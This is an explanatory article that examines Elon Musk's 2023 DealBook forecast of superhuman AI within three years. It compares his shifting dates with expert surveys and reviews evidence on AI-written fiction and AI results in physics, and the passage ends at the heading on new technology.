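# Elon Musk's 2023 forecast that AI would outdo the smartest human within three years

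## What Musk said, and what would make it true

On 29 November 2023, Elon Musk said that artificial intelligence (AI) smarter than the smartest human was less than three years away. He was speaking in New York at the DealBook Summit, The New York Times's annual conference, in an interview with Andrew Ross Sorkin, a columnist at the paper. As examples of what such an AI could do, Musk said it could write a novel as good as one by J. K. Rowling, discover new physics, or invent new technology. The three years ran out on 29 November 2026. Whether he was right depends on what AI can do now and on what he meant. It is hard to tell exactly what he meant, because his answer lasted about half a minute and he changed direction in the middle of it.

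Musk had a stake in the question. He co-founded OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, later fell out with it, and in July 2023 launched a competitor, xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok. (The quarrel went on for years. Fortune (2026) reported that the opposing lawyer at a trial told jurors Musk had lost a power struggle and was nursing "sour grapes".) The interview came days after OpenAI's board had dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and then reinstated him. Musk told Sorkin he had found nobody who knew the reason. The Verge's *Elon Musk Archive* (2023), which collects posts that reporters wrote during the event, reported that he suspected a recent breakthrough was behind it. He said a rival had probably discovered something dangerous just before the conversation turned to dates.

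### The exchange

The fullest record is Rev's transcript, *DealBook Summit 2023 Elon Musk Interview* (2023), where the passage starts at about 52 minutes. Musk had been comparing AI to a magic genie, and when Sorkin asked how far the genie was from getting out of the bottle, Musk said it was "certainly poking its head out". Sorkin then brought up artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Musk joked that a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, are a file of figures, "and that's our digital god". He added that he thought it was "coming pretty fast".

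Sorkin asked Musk for a date and included a warning in the question: "You famously have admitted to overstating how quickly things will happen". Musk neither disputed this nor made any allowance for it. He proposed his own threshold of ability instead of adopting the term AGI, asking "smarter than the smartest human at anything?" Sorkin said "Yep". Because they agreed on the threshold before Musk gave a date, the phrase is hard to dismiss as a slip.

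Musk then added that the AI might not be "quite smarter than all humans", which he immediately corrected to "machine-augmented humans", since people have computers. Outdoing them would be a harder test. In Riyadh a year later, Fortune (2024) reported, he similarly distinguished anything a human can do from "what all humans can do combined". The DealBook forecast thus compares AI with the smartest single person, working without a machine.

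Such an AI "can write as good a novel as, say, JK Rowling", Musk said, "or discover new physics, or invent new technology". He then said, "I would say that we're less than three years from that point."

Musk's wording is garbled between the threshold and the examples. In Rev's transcript he says "it's more than any", breaks off, and resumes with the novel. Metacast's *Sunday Special*, a transcript of the podcast edition, has the same broken phrase with a "you know" in the gap, so the stumble is most likely Musk's own. The obvious completion is "any human". The Metacast text also omits speakers' names and Sorkin's "Yep", and it runs the threshold straight on from his question, so a reader could easily attribute the words "smarter than the smartest human" to Sorkin. Rev attributes them to Musk. Both transcripts, and the quotation that The Verge posted on the day, have the same three feats,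 the same "or" between them and the same "less than three years", which are the parts that decide whether the forecast is true.

### Two readings and a due date

The interview took place on 29 November 2023, according to a photo caption in Meyer (2023), *Elon Musk admits X is on death row*. Rev's page is dated 30 November, the day after. The three-year forecast therefore comes due on 29 November 2026.

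It is less clear what should have happened by then. On the strictest reading, the forecast comes true only if AI is better than the best human at everything. On the loosest reading, it comes true if AI has done at least one of the three feats Musk named.

The case for the strict reading starts with the phrase "at anything", which can mean "at anything you care to pick" or "at something or other". The second sense would have made the forecast empty, because a computer had beaten the world chess champion in 1997. Musk's other remarks from that month also support the strict reading. On 2 November, in London with the British prime minister Rishi Sunak, he had also predicted something "smarter than the smartest human" and said there would come a point "where no job is needed", according to Fortune (2023). An AI that made all jobs unnecessary would have to be good at much more than novels and physics.

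But Musk's examples are easier than the threshold they illustrate. Rowling is among the most popular novelists alive, but few critics would call her the best ever, and Musk asked only for a novel "as good" as hers. People of ordinary ability invent new technology. If "that point" at the end of his answer refers to the examples, as the word order suggests, he predicted much less than an AI that is better than every human at everything.

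On the loose reading, the forecast is true if the AI can do any one of the three things Musk listed, because in logic a list joined by "or" is true when one item is. In everyday English, "or" after "can" usually covers every option. Somebody who says she can cook Thai or Italian food is claiming she can cook both. Musk probably meant that the AI would be capable of all three. The loose reading is therefore generous to him, which makes it useful, because a forecast that fails on this reading also fails on any stricter one.

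Several other things stay open on either reading.

Musk did not say how the novel would be judged. Hardly any human novelists match Rowling in sales, but many might match her in a blind comparison by ordinary readers. He also did not define "new physics" or "new technology".

He also did not say whether the AI had to be publicly released. He said "we" were less than three years from that point, which is about such a system existing, so a model running only in a company's own data center would seem to qualify. But outsiders can check an unreleased system only through what its maker chooses to publish.

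Developers now set many AI agents to work on one problem. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps with little or no human help. Musk compared AI with one person, and thousands of agents working in parallel look more like a research institute. Still, he described the AI by what it would produce and put no limit on how much machinery it could use, so it is hard to exclude a team of agents. He did, however, treat a person with a computer as a separate and stronger competitor, so a discovery that a physicist steers from start to finish belongs to that competitor at least as much as to the AI.

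Finally, Musk gave no probability. "I would say" sounds like a best guess, but it could mean anything from slightly more likely than not to nearly certain. A forecaster who gives a 55% chance and is wrong has made a much smaller error than one who gave 95%. We can judge whether Musk's forecast came true and, if it didn't, how far off it was, but not how overconfident he was.

### How reporters retold it

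Most people met the forecast second-hand, and the retellings set different tests.

The New York Times' own summary the next day, *Musk's Bombshell Warning to Advertisers, and Other Summit Highlights* (2023), left out both the comparison with the smartest human and the three feats. It said Musk predicted that AI could reach "the point of problem-solving like the human brain", or artificial general intelligence, in less than three years. The Times revised the article several times, but the sentence was unchanged a day later. The wording is partly excusable because Musk was answering a question from Sorkin about AGI. But it makes the forecast much easier to fulfill, since an AI that solves problems like a human brain might only equal an average person, and Musk had spoken of outdoing the smartest.

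There is no agreed test for AGI. Musk generally uses the term to mean AI smarter than the smartest human, which is more demanding than the common meaning. The AI critic Gary Marcus, for example, drafted a $100,000 bet against Musk's optimism and set five specific conditions for settling it (Marcus, 2022). An AI that met any three would count as AGI. A system could therefore fail two of the five and still pass, which the strict reading of the DealBook forecast would not allow.

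Other outlets reported different parts of the forecast. The Verge wrote in its headline that Musk thought "super intelligent AI" was three years off, but quoted only the feats in the post below, where its reporter noted that "definition matters" in such talk. The Western Standard, a Canadian news site, also left out the threshold and wrote that software would produce the novel, the physics or the technology "within three years". The cryptocurrency site U.Today kept both the threshold and the feats but presented them as a prediction about AGI. Someone who read only the Western Standard would now check for a novel or a discovery, while someone who read only the Times would look for a machine that thinks roughly like a person, so the two could agree on the facts and still reach opposite verdicts.

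### "Digital God" and the copyright suits

Less than four minutes after the forecast, Musk made another while discussing copyright with Sorkin. Sorkin suggested that AI companies say they do not train on protected work, and Musk called that claim a lie. Techdirt's *Elon Says Copyright/AI Lawsuits Don’t Matter* pointed out that both men were wrong, since OpenAI had already admitted the practice in court and defended it as fair use, the American rule that permits some copying without the owner's consent. Sorkin then asked what the original owners should think. Musk said he didn't know, except that "by the time these lawsuits are decided, we'll have digital God", and people could put the question to it.

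He had used the same phrase minutes earlier as a joke about a file of numbers, so it would be a mistake to read too much into it. As a forecast, it has no calendar date, and its deadline is whenever the courts finish. Techdirt thought it unrealistic that any such AI would arrive before then, and called it wishful thinking to expect AGI to make courts or copyright law obsolete.

Three years later, the answer depends on which lawsuits "these" were. At least one that was pending at the time has since led to a ruling. The comedian Sarah Silverman and two other authors sued Meta and OpenAI in 2023 (Fortune, 2025), and in June 2025 the judge in the Meta case sided with the company. The Verge's *What Meta and Anthropic really won in court* covered that decision and one from the same week about Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, and concluded that the companies had won, "Sort of." If the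 Meta ruling counts, Musk's remark came due in June 2025, about seventeen months before his main forecast, and the best chatbots then were a long way from godlike.

The "sort of" fits Anthropic's case. Judge William Alsup held that training on books was fair use and "quintessentially transformative", but, as Fortune (2025) reported, he sent the company to trial over the pirated copies it had downloaded. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion. Mills (2026), in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*, dates the settlement's approval to July 2026. Authors did not sue until 2024, so Musk cannot have had this case in mind in 2023.

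In the only appellate ruling so far, the Third Circuit on 29 September 2026 upheld a win for the publisher Thomson Reuters over Ross Intelligence, a defunct startup that had used material from Thomson Reuters' legal database to build a search tool. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* describes it as the first American appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* notes that the judges were careful to say the case was not about generative AI, which writes text or makes pictures, so the ruling's reach is uncertain.

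The suits against OpenAI, the company Sorkin had named in his question, are still undecided. Hendrix (2026) traces their course in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*. The Authors Guild sued in September 2023, two months before the interview, and the Times sued in December, a month after it. In April 2025 a dozen such cases went to one judge in Manhattan, Sidney Stein. The parties asked him this September to rule on fair use without a trial, and on 6 November he accepted 56 briefs from outsiders. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, counts 10.8 million works at stake for the publishers. Plaintiffs are still filing new cases, and Harfield (2026), in *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026*, counts eight in November alone. Musk was right at least that the courts would be slow, and if he meant the suits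 against OpenAI, his deadline for a digital God has not yet passed.

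## How Musk's date moved, and how others' forecasts compare

The DealBook forecast was one of at least a dozen in which Musk put a date on AI outdoing people. He began making them in 2017 and was still making them two months before the DealBook forecast came due. The table lists his forecasts about AI's overall intelligence. The recurring thresholds are any one human, all humans combined, and anything digital. Some entries list only "AGI" because Musk used that term or was asked about it. He usually uses it to mean AI that beats any one human.

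| When he spoke | Threshold | Due date |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Better than humans at everything | Around 2030 to 2040 |
| 2022 | AGI | 2029 |
| July 2023 | Superintelligence | 2028 or 2029 ("five or six years") |
| 29 November 2023 (DealBook) | Any one human | 29 November 2026 |
| April 2024 | Any one human | Around the end of 2025 |
| April 2024 | All humans combined | About April 2029 |
| May 2024 | AGI | 2025 ("Next year") |
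| October 2025 | AGI, in the form of Grok 5 (a 10% chance) | None given |
| December 2025 | AGI, built by xAI | Perhaps 2026 |
| January 2026 (Davos) | Any one human | Perhaps the end of 2026, no later than 2027 |
| January 2026 (Davos) | All humans combined | 2030 or 2031 |
| July 2026 | All humans combined | About July 2031 |
| 31 August 2026 | Anything digital | End of 2027 |
| September 2026 | "All fields" | End of 2027, or 2028 at the latest |

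### Nearer until April 2024, later since

Musk made his 2017 forecast in reply to a study's prediction that AI would outperform humans at everything by 2060. He put the date at around 2030 to 2040, according to Mehta (2026) in *Elon Musk Says AI Could Master Every Field By 2028*. In 2022 he told Twitter co-founder Jack Dorsey that AGI would most likely arrive by 2029. Wadhwa and Marcus responded with a public challenge in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000*. In July 2023, the month he launched xAI, he said superintelligence was five or six years away, Reuters reported. Four months later, at DealBook, he shortened that estimate by roughly two years.

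Musk moved the date earlier again in April 2024. In an interview streamed on X with Nicolai Tangen, who runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, he guessed that AI would be "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year". That was eleven months before the end of the three-year period he gave at DealBook. Morris (2024), in *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year*, compared the new date with his earlier one, 2029, and left out the DealBook forecast, which made the change look more sudden than it was.

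In *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*, Marcus quoted Musk's reasoning that the hardware devoted to AI was growing at least tenfold a year, and perhaps tenfold every six to nine months, with many software breakthroughs on top. Getting a date from that growth rate also requires knowing how much computing it takes to match the smartest human, and Musk offered no figure for that. If the hardware did grow tenfold a year, about 260 times as much was running by the end of August 2026, when he still put superhuman AI more than a year away.

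In May 2024 Logan Kilpatrick, a product head at Google, asked how long it would be until AGI, and Musk answered "Next year". Gizmodo recounted the exchange near the end of 2025 in *Elon Musk Predicts AGI by 2026*.

Since then his dates have only moved later. In October 2025 he gave Grok 5, a forthcoming xAI model, a 10% chance of becoming the first AGI, as Molla (2026) reports in *Musk says Tesla will be one of first companies to reach AGI*. This is the only probability in the table. It covers a single model, so he may have given the whole industry better odds, but it strongly suggests that he no longer expected AGI by the end of 2025. In December he told xAI's staff that the company might reach AGI in 2026, according to a Business Insider report that Gizmodo relayed. At Davos in January 2026 he told Larry Fink, the head of the investment firm BlackRock, that AI might be smarter than any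 human by the end of that year and "no later than next year", according to the World Economic Forum's transcript.

Musk's forecast at Davos was one to two years later than his earlier date of the end of 2025, although Mehta describes it as another step in a timeline that "keeps shrinking".

The two most recent forecasts were replies on X. On 31 August 2026 Musk told Guillermo Rauch, chief executive of the software company Vercel, that by the end of 2027 AI would outdo people at "anything digital", by which he meant any task that involves no physical work. Free Press Journal's *AI Will Do Anything Digital At A Superhuman Level By 2027-End* adds a list of professions, including law and accounting, that is not in Musk's post. The list came from a summary circulating on X.

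In September he replied to the AI researcher François Chollet, who had predicted in 2021 that almost every branch of science would become a branch of computer science within 10 to 20 years. Musk called this conservative and said AI would "beat all fields by the end of next year or maybe 2028". In this context, "fields" probably means scientific fields. Musk was talking about AI outdoing scientists, though, while Chollet had described how they would work.

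### The slippage in numbers

In the 33 months from DealBook to the August 2026 post, the due date moved about 13 months, from 29 November 2026 to the end of 2027. It slipped by about 0.4 months per month, where a rate of 1 would mean the goal never got any closer. Measured from April 2024, the date slipped faster, moving 24 months in 29, or about 0.8 months per month.

Musk put the goal 36 months away at DealBook, 21 months away in April 2024 and 16 months away in August 2026. If the time remaining keeps shrinking at its average pace since DealBook, it will reach zero in late 2028. At its average pace since April 2024, it will reach zero in 2034. Each estimate rests on only two forecasts, so the difference between them mostly shows how little anyone can extrapolate from Musk's dates.

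The thresholds also differ, which may account for some of the 13 months. "Anything digital" leaves out physical work, so it is easier to meet than being better than people at everything. But it requires AI to be superhuman at every digital task, which is harder than the three feats Musk named at DealBook.

His forecasts about all humans combined are easier to compare, because the wording barely changed. In April 2024 he expected the total "sentient compute" of AI to exceed all humans in five years. Gizmodo quoted another version, in which the humans work together and use computers, and the date is again "probably five years away". In July 2026 Musk told Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor of The Economist, that AI might exceed the sum of human intelligence in around five years, according to the transcript *Elon Musk on AI* (2026). The predicted date had therefore moved 27 months later, the same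 amount of time that had passed since April 2024, even though AI had made enormous progress. Five years is a round number, though, and he may not have meant it precisely.

In the same interview he said that by about 2031 "there really won't be anything that AI can't do better than humans", apart perhaps from being human. That is close to the strict reading of the DealBook forecast, but with a later date. Five weeks later he predicted that AI would reach this level in anything digital by the end of 2027. The two dates are compatible if he expects physical work to take AI several more years.

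In the August post, three months before the DealBook forecast came due, Musk wrote that AI able to do anything digital at a superhuman level was still to come. An AI better than the best human at everything would already be able to do that, so he evidently did not think AI had met the strict reading of the forecast. He could still have believed that it had written a good novel or found some new physics, so the post doesn't show whether he thought AI had met the loose reading.

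Musk used a much lower standard in court. In February 2024, three months after DealBook, he sued OpenAI, and his lawyers argued that GPT-4, released in March 2023, was already AGI. They defined AGI as a machine with intelligence for a wide variety of tasks, like a human. This definition helped their case because OpenAI's license to Microsoft excluded AGI, so if GPT-4 was AGI, Microsoft had no right to it. By that definition, AGI already existed when Musk spoke to Sorkin. Less than six weeks after filing the suit, Musk told Tangen that AI smarter than any one human was still more than a year and a half away. The two claims are consistent, since a machine can have a human's breadth without matching the smartest person. Musk withdrew the suit in June 2024, before a judge could rule on whether GPT-4 was AGI.

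### Do the dates serve his companies?

Musk's critics attribute the pattern to self-interest. Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, compared the April 2024 and August 2026 forecasts and wrote that Musk had quietly moved the date from 2025 to 2027. Marcus said Musk's projections miss "invariably in the same self-serving drive-up-his-stock direction". Gizmodo made a similar charge, citing Musk's actions in 2023. That March, he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development. Less than a month later it emerged that he was building his own AI project at Twitter, and in July he announced xAI. Gizmodo concluded that his real complaint had been OpenAI's lead.

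The timing fits, since Musk made several of these forecasts while his companies were raising money or soon after. When he gave his earliest date, in April 2024, he was trying to persuade investors to put billions into xAI at a valuation of $18 billion, Morris reported. His December 2025 remarks to xAI's staff came with the news that the company was raising $20 billion to $30 billion a year. In March 2026 he said that Tesla would be one of the first companies to reach AGI, which Molla read as extending the story from xAI to the carmaker. He gave the Economist interview a month after SpaceX, which by then owned xAI, sold shares to the public and made him the world's first trillionaire, as Ingham (2026) reported in *Musk says AI will surpass human intelligence within five years*.

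But Musk runs several companies and is nearly always raising money for one of them, so almost any forecast he makes will fall near a share sale. A better test is whether his dates changed once he had an AI company to promote. They moved from 2029, the date he gave in 2022, to late 2026 at DealBook. But ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out in between, and AI researchers with no stake in xAI also brought their dates forward over the same period. Musk's statement in the Economist interview that Anthropic was now the leader in AI is also evidence against the charge, because it would be odd to volunteer that if his only aim were to talk up his own stock.

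A less cynical explanation, based on his record, is that Musk is too optimistic about nearly everything. Morris lists self-driving Teslas that were always coming soon, a Mars flight planned for 2024, and a Cybertruck that arrived more than two years late. Musk could at least influence those schedules because the products were his own. AI smarter than the smartest human could come from any laboratory, so his delays at Tesla and SpaceX are only a rough guide to the accuracy of his AI forecast.

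Marcus has repeatedly tried to get Musk to bet on his dates. After the $100,000 bet of 2022, which grew to $500,000, he offered to bet $1 million against the April 2024 forecast. Damion Hankejh, an investor, quickly offered to raise that to $10 million. Marcus offered another $1 million against the August 2026 post. Marcus says Musk responded to neither of the million-dollar offers. Musk's silence is only weak evidence that he doubts his own dates, because $1 million is about a millionth of his wealth and accepting would have given a persistent critic a great deal of publicity. But his silence does mean that he has never had to agree on exact conditions for winning or losing, which would have clarified much of what he left vague at DealBook.

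When Fink asked for last words at the end of the Davos conversation, Musk defended optimism, saying that for quality of life it is better to be "an optimist and wrong rather than a pessimist and right". That may be sensible advice on how to live, but it doesn't help anyone who has to plan around his dates.

### What others expected in 2023

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, spoke at the same DealBook Summit, and Sorkin asked him whether he expected AGI within ten years. Huang said yes, depending on the definition, Business Insider reported. He defined it as software that can take a wide range of tests of basic intelligence and get results "fairly competitive to a normal human". He expected that within five years, so by late 2028, according to the fuller quotation in the Hermiston Herald's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says AGI will be here in 5 years*. In its summary of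 the summit, The New York Times reported that he said at least a decade, which doesn't match that quotation.

Musk therefore predicted that something much harder would happen two years sooner. Huang also said that day, "We can’t reason yet", and would not guess when AI models would be able to. Less than ten months later, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason through problems step by step. Huang turned out to be too cautious, even though he sells the chips that AI runs on and had as much reason as Musk to promise a lot.

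OpenAI's forecast was closer to Huang's date. In a July 2023 post on superintelligence, it said AGI could arrive within the decade, according to Shin (2023) in *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I*.

AI researchers as a group expected a much longer wait. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports an October 2023 survey, conducted a month before DealBook, of 2,778 people who had recently published at six leading AI venues. Assuming that science continued without disruption, their combined forecast was a 10% chance that unaided machines would outperform humans at every task by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047. That milestone is close to the strict reading of Musk's DealBook forecast, which gave a timeline of "less than three years."

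The 2047 date was 13 years earlier than the one in the same team's 2022 survey. That survey covered only two of the six venues, but the wider sample probably doesn't explain the change, because Grace and colleagues found that researchers from those two venues held very similar opinions to the full sample where they checked. Experts' dates, like Musk's, were quickly getting earlier in 2023.

The researchers' answers also depended heavily on how the question was worded. When asked when machines could do every occupation, rather than every task, they gave a 50% chance by 2116, which is 69 years later. The two questions are nearly the same, so the gap suggests that few respondents had a settled view.

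Musk's forecast could miss its due date of 29 November 2026 and still be closer than the researchers' forecast, which gave even odds that AI would be better than people at every task by 2047. The midpoint between those dates is about 2037, so Musk will have been closer if AI reaches that level before then.

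## The three feats he named: a novel, new physics, new technology

When Musk launched Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, nineteen months after DealBook, he called it better than PhD level in every academic subject but conceded that it "has not yet invented new technologies or discovered new physics", according to PinkNews' *Elon Musk unveils Grok 4 in the wake of Nazi controversy* (2025). He said these feats were "just a matter of time". He was talking about Grok, but he also called Grok 4 the smartest AI in the world, so he is unlikely to have thought that a rival had achieved either feat.

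Buntz (2025), in *xAI releases Grok 4, claiming Ph.D.-level smarts across all fields*, also quotes the dates Musk gave. Musk said Grok might discover new technologies by the end of 2025, and he would be "shocked" if it hadn't by the end of 2026. He said it might discover new physics in 2026 and would "almost certainly" do so within two years, or by July 2027. That is seven months after the DealBook forecast came due, so by mid-2025 he treated new physics before the due date as possible rather than likely. Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’* kept that hedge, but TheWrap's *Musk Debuts New ‘Superhuman’ Grok 4 AI Update* dropped it and described AI as being about to make the discovery.

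In PinkNews's account, Musk added a condition he hadn't set at DealBook, that the new technologies would be "actually useful". He doesn't mention a novel in any of these reports. The nearest thing is his prediction of a "watchable" AI film in 2026, which is a lower standard than matching Harry Potter.

### A novel as good as Rowling's

A novel could match one of Rowling's in sales, in critics' opinion, or in the opinion of readers who don't know who wrote it.

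Blind comparison is a fairer way to judge an AI-written novel against J.K. Rowling's than sales or critical standing. Her Harry Potter books have sold more than 600 million copies, and no AI-written novel is known to have come near that, but sales depend on publishers, films and luck as well as on the writing. Critical standing takes years to build, and a critic who knows that a machine wrote the book isn't judging the text alone.

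The best evidence of that kind comes from Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*. They had AI models and writers trained in leading American creative-writing programs write excerpts of up to 450 words in the style of 50 celebrated authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood. Readers then compared a human excerpt with an AI excerpt, without knowing which was which, and chose which was better written and which was closer to the author's style. In all, 28 readers with creative-writing training and 516 college-educated members of the public made 10,920 judgments.

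In one version of the test, the models had only instructions and a few samples. In another, the researchers first fine-tuned ChatGPT (trained it further) on one author's complete works, and repeated this for 30 of the authors. The table shows how often readers preferred the AI excerpt for its writing quality.

| Readers | AI with instructions only | AI fine-tuned on the author's books |
|---|---|---|
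| Trained in creative writing | About 27% | 58% |
| General public | About 57% | 70% |

The table's instructions-only percentages are calculated from the odds ratios that Chakrabarty and colleagues report, which look more dramatic. The 70% in the table, for example, corresponds to an odds ratio of 5.42 in the study. At 70%, the odds of picking the AI are 2.33 to 1 and the odds of picking the human are 0.43 to 1. Dividing the first by the second gives the odds ratio, which counts the same preference twice.

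Even so, trained writers preferred fine-tuned AI's writing to that of other trained writers, which few people would have predicted in 2023. The AI did better on quality for 28 of the 30 authors. Fine-tuning also seems to have removed the clichés that made its writing recognizable. A leading AI detector flagged 97% of the excerpts AI wrote from instructions alone and 3% of those it wrote after fine-tuning.

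This still falls short of the novel Musk forecast. The human competitors were imitating Han Kang or Rushdie, so the AI outdid other imitators but was never compared with the authors themselves, and it might have lost to them. People also supplied much of what went into the winning excerpts, since the writers and models all worked from detailed descriptions of the content, and the fine-tuned model was trained on prose from an author's whole career. Members of the public barely agreed with one another about quality. Their agreement score for the fine-tuned excerpts was 0.12, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement.

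Length is the biggest problem. A novel of 100,000 words is more than 220 times as long as the longest excerpt. An excerpt can show voice and command of a sentence, but Rowling's admirers mostly praise other things, such as a plot that hides clues in plain sight and reveals their significance several hundred pages later. A model could win every 450-word comparison and still write a bad novel. Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that people also write novels piece by piece, so good excerpts are useful building blocks. They acknowledge that the models of the time could not keep plot, theme and quality together over thousands of words without help, though they expected that models eventually would. Companies such as Sudowrite already help customers write whole books with AI, but the customers direct the writing.

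The study tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which all date from 2024 and were long out of date by November 2026. Their successors may well be able to write a novel that ordinary readers would rate as highly as one of Rowling's. Showing this would take a blind test in which readers compare a complete AI novel with a complete human one, and no such test is known. The feat is unproven, but Musk probably has a better excuse here than on the other two, because the evidence is missing rather than against him.

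### New physics

About 23 minutes before he made the forecast, Musk hinted at what he meant by new physics. According to Rev's transcript, he said one of the questions that drive him is whether any new physics remains to be found, and he pointed to "real questions around dark matter and dark energy". Dark matter is the unseen material whose gravity holds galaxies together, and dark energy is the name for whatever is speeding up the expansion of the universe. Explaining either would probably require a new particle or a new law of nature, confirmed by observation. Particle physicists normally use "new physics" in this sense.

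When the forecast expired, AI had made no generally recognized major discovery in physics, according to Huxiu's *数学已被AI 攻陷，物理学还能撑多久？* (2026), a Chinese survey of the field published the next day. AI had found new results within existing theories and given one of those theories a firmer mathematical foundation, and either could count as "new physics" on a generous reading.

*Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero* (Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues, February 2026) reports a result about gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Physicists calculate the chance of each outcome of a collision from a quantity called a scattering amplitude. Each gluon's spin points along its direction of travel or against it, labeled plus or minus. Physicists had often presumed that, in the simplest approximation, the amplitude is zero if exactly one gluon is minus and the rest are plus.

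The usual argument that the amplitude is zero depends on a convenient choice of reference direction. That choice is not allowed when the gluons' momenta line up in a special way that the physicists call half-collinear, so the amplitude can then be nonzero. Three of the physicists had suspected this before they turned to AI, and Guevara had derived an expression for the amplitudes, but it was unwieldy, with 32 terms for just six gluons.

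GPT-5.2 Pro guessed a much simpler formula that works for any number of gluons in one special region, where the core of the amplitude is always 1, −1 or 0. An unreleased OpenAI model then proved the formula in 12 hours, and the physicists spent a week checking it by hand and writing it up, according to Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026).

Alex Lupsasca, a physicist who had joined OpenAI the previous October, told the Gazette it was "the first significant discovery in theoretical physics that is done by an AI". His former teacher Andrew Strominger, who chose the problem, was less sure how much the AI had been needed. He said the team might have found a trick the next day, or never. In Musk's terms this looks like the work of machine-augmented humans. Four experts picked the question, spotted that the accepted answer might be wrong and worked out the cases from which the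 AI guessed the pattern, the step on which they had been stuck.

The formula also describes a situation that cannot occur in a particle collider, because half-collinear gluons of this kind require momenta that are complex numbers, or a spacetime with two dimensions of time. Theorists study such settings because they can expose hidden structure in a theory. In ordinary cases the old belief still holds. *The facts on quantum self-dual Einstein gravity and self-dual Yang-Mills theory* (2026) goes through the proof that these amplitudes vanish for four or more particles and notes the half-collinear exception.

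**Yang–Mills theory.** In late October 2026 OpenAI announced an AI proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists. The result is mathematical rather than a discovery about nature, since physicists have relied on the theory for decades. *Yang-Mills Exists*, a post on the physics blog 4gravitons (2026), explains that Yang and Mills wrote down this type of theory in 1954 and that it describes every fundamental force except gravity. Physicists use it through well-tested approximations and simulations, but nobody had shown that the exact quantum theory behind them makes sense by a mathematician's standards. The AI proof shows this for the pure theory, which contains the carriers of the force and no matter. This is the first part of one of the Millennium Prize problems, which carry a prize of a million dollars each.

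OpenAI sent the proof to the Nobel laureate David Gross, who assembled a committee of five physicists and mathematicians to review it. A computer had already verified the logic, so the committee's main job was to check that the theorem was the one OpenAI had announced. In their statement of 25 November, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) say that OpenAI's formal theorem was at first "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory it constructed was Yang–Mills. They devised stronger tests, and the proof passed them.

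They also complain that "the earlier work on which the construction rests is not properly credited". This matters for the forecast because it means that the AI was building on human work more than OpenAI's account made clear. 4gravitons wrote in early November that OpenAI had also revealed little about how it got the result, so outsiders could not tell how much its staff had guided the AI.

Every mathematician who had tried to prove this had failed, so the proof is a better candidate for superhuman work in mathematics than the gluon formula, though it changes less in physics. According to Huxiu, physicists see the 1,147-page proof as putting something they already took for granted on firmer ground. It does not predict a new particle or change the expected result of any experiment. KITP's *Statement by the Yang-Mills Working Group* describes a broader AI result that also concerns the theory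 of quarks and possible completions of the Standard Model, physicists' current theory of particles. That result could be more important to physicists. But when the committee released the rest of OpenAI's material, four days before the DealBook forecast came due, it marked every item as unassessed.

**Calculation.** *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested how good AI is at everyday theoretical physics, which neither of the two results above shows. Its 50 unpublished problems came from specialists in fields ranging from fluid flow to black holes. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less, but no physicist could attempt more than a fraction of them. GPT-6 Astra, working alone with web access and ordinary software, solved 49 at an average cost of under $3 each. Without the web, it solved 92%.

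Astra's score at first seemed to be nearly 90%. Kagan-Kans reports in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (2026) that when the researchers showed Astra the human solutions and asked where it had gone wrong, it instead identified subtle mistakes in the humans' work. One of the faulty solutions came from Andreas Karch of the University of Texas at Austin, who now gives Astra one of his old papers a day and says it finds something to comment on in nearly all of them.

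So AI probably already beats the best human physicists at well-defined calculations. But Chandra and colleagues call their problems "turn-the-crank" research, in which a known technique extends a known result, and they deliberately left out important open questions. They also write that AI agents working on their own have not yet achieved a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics. This is compatible with Lupsasca's description of the gluon result, because the AI did not work alone there.

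Their explanation for the gap is that a theorist has to construct a theory, decide what to ask of it and turn the question into a calculation before there is a problem of the kind they tested. *Is Physics Dead?* (Sous, 2026) makes a similar point with the example of Robert Laughlin, whose 1983 explanation of a puzzling behavior of electrons won him a Nobel Prize. A direct calculation would have been too large for any computer, so Laughlin guessed the form of the answer.

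Physicists disagree about how long people will keep this advantage. Matthew Ginsberg of Google DeepMind, speaking for himself at a meeting that Physics World covered, said that asking good questions was still entirely a human job and that language models give the consensus answer when physics needs answers that depart from it. Suvrat Raju, who co-led TheoPhysEval, told Kagan-Kans that "we've kind of hit the ceiling of well-defined calculations that people can do", and he plans no second version of the test. Juan Maldacena, an eminent theorist, uses AI to search the literature and do calculations that would once have been too long, neither of which requires the AI to come up with the idea.

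Musk had made much the same distinction at DealBook, where he said that in physics, once you can properly frame the question, "the answer is actually the easy part". By his deadline, AI was excellent at answering questions that had been properly framed.

New physics also has to be confirmed by experiment, which can take decades. Theorists proposed the Higgs boson in 1964 and experimenters found it in 2012, so an AI that proposed the correct theory of dark matter in early 2026 would most likely still be waiting for confirmation. Huxiu mentions researchers who say they have used Astra to work out a new approach to quantum gravity, which neither an experiment nor a proof checker can currently test. An AI could have avoided the wait by finding a new effect in existing data, but no such discovery has been recognized. Musk said at the Grok 4 launch that "the ultimate test for an AI is reality",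 and by that test AI had not discovered new physics.

### New technology

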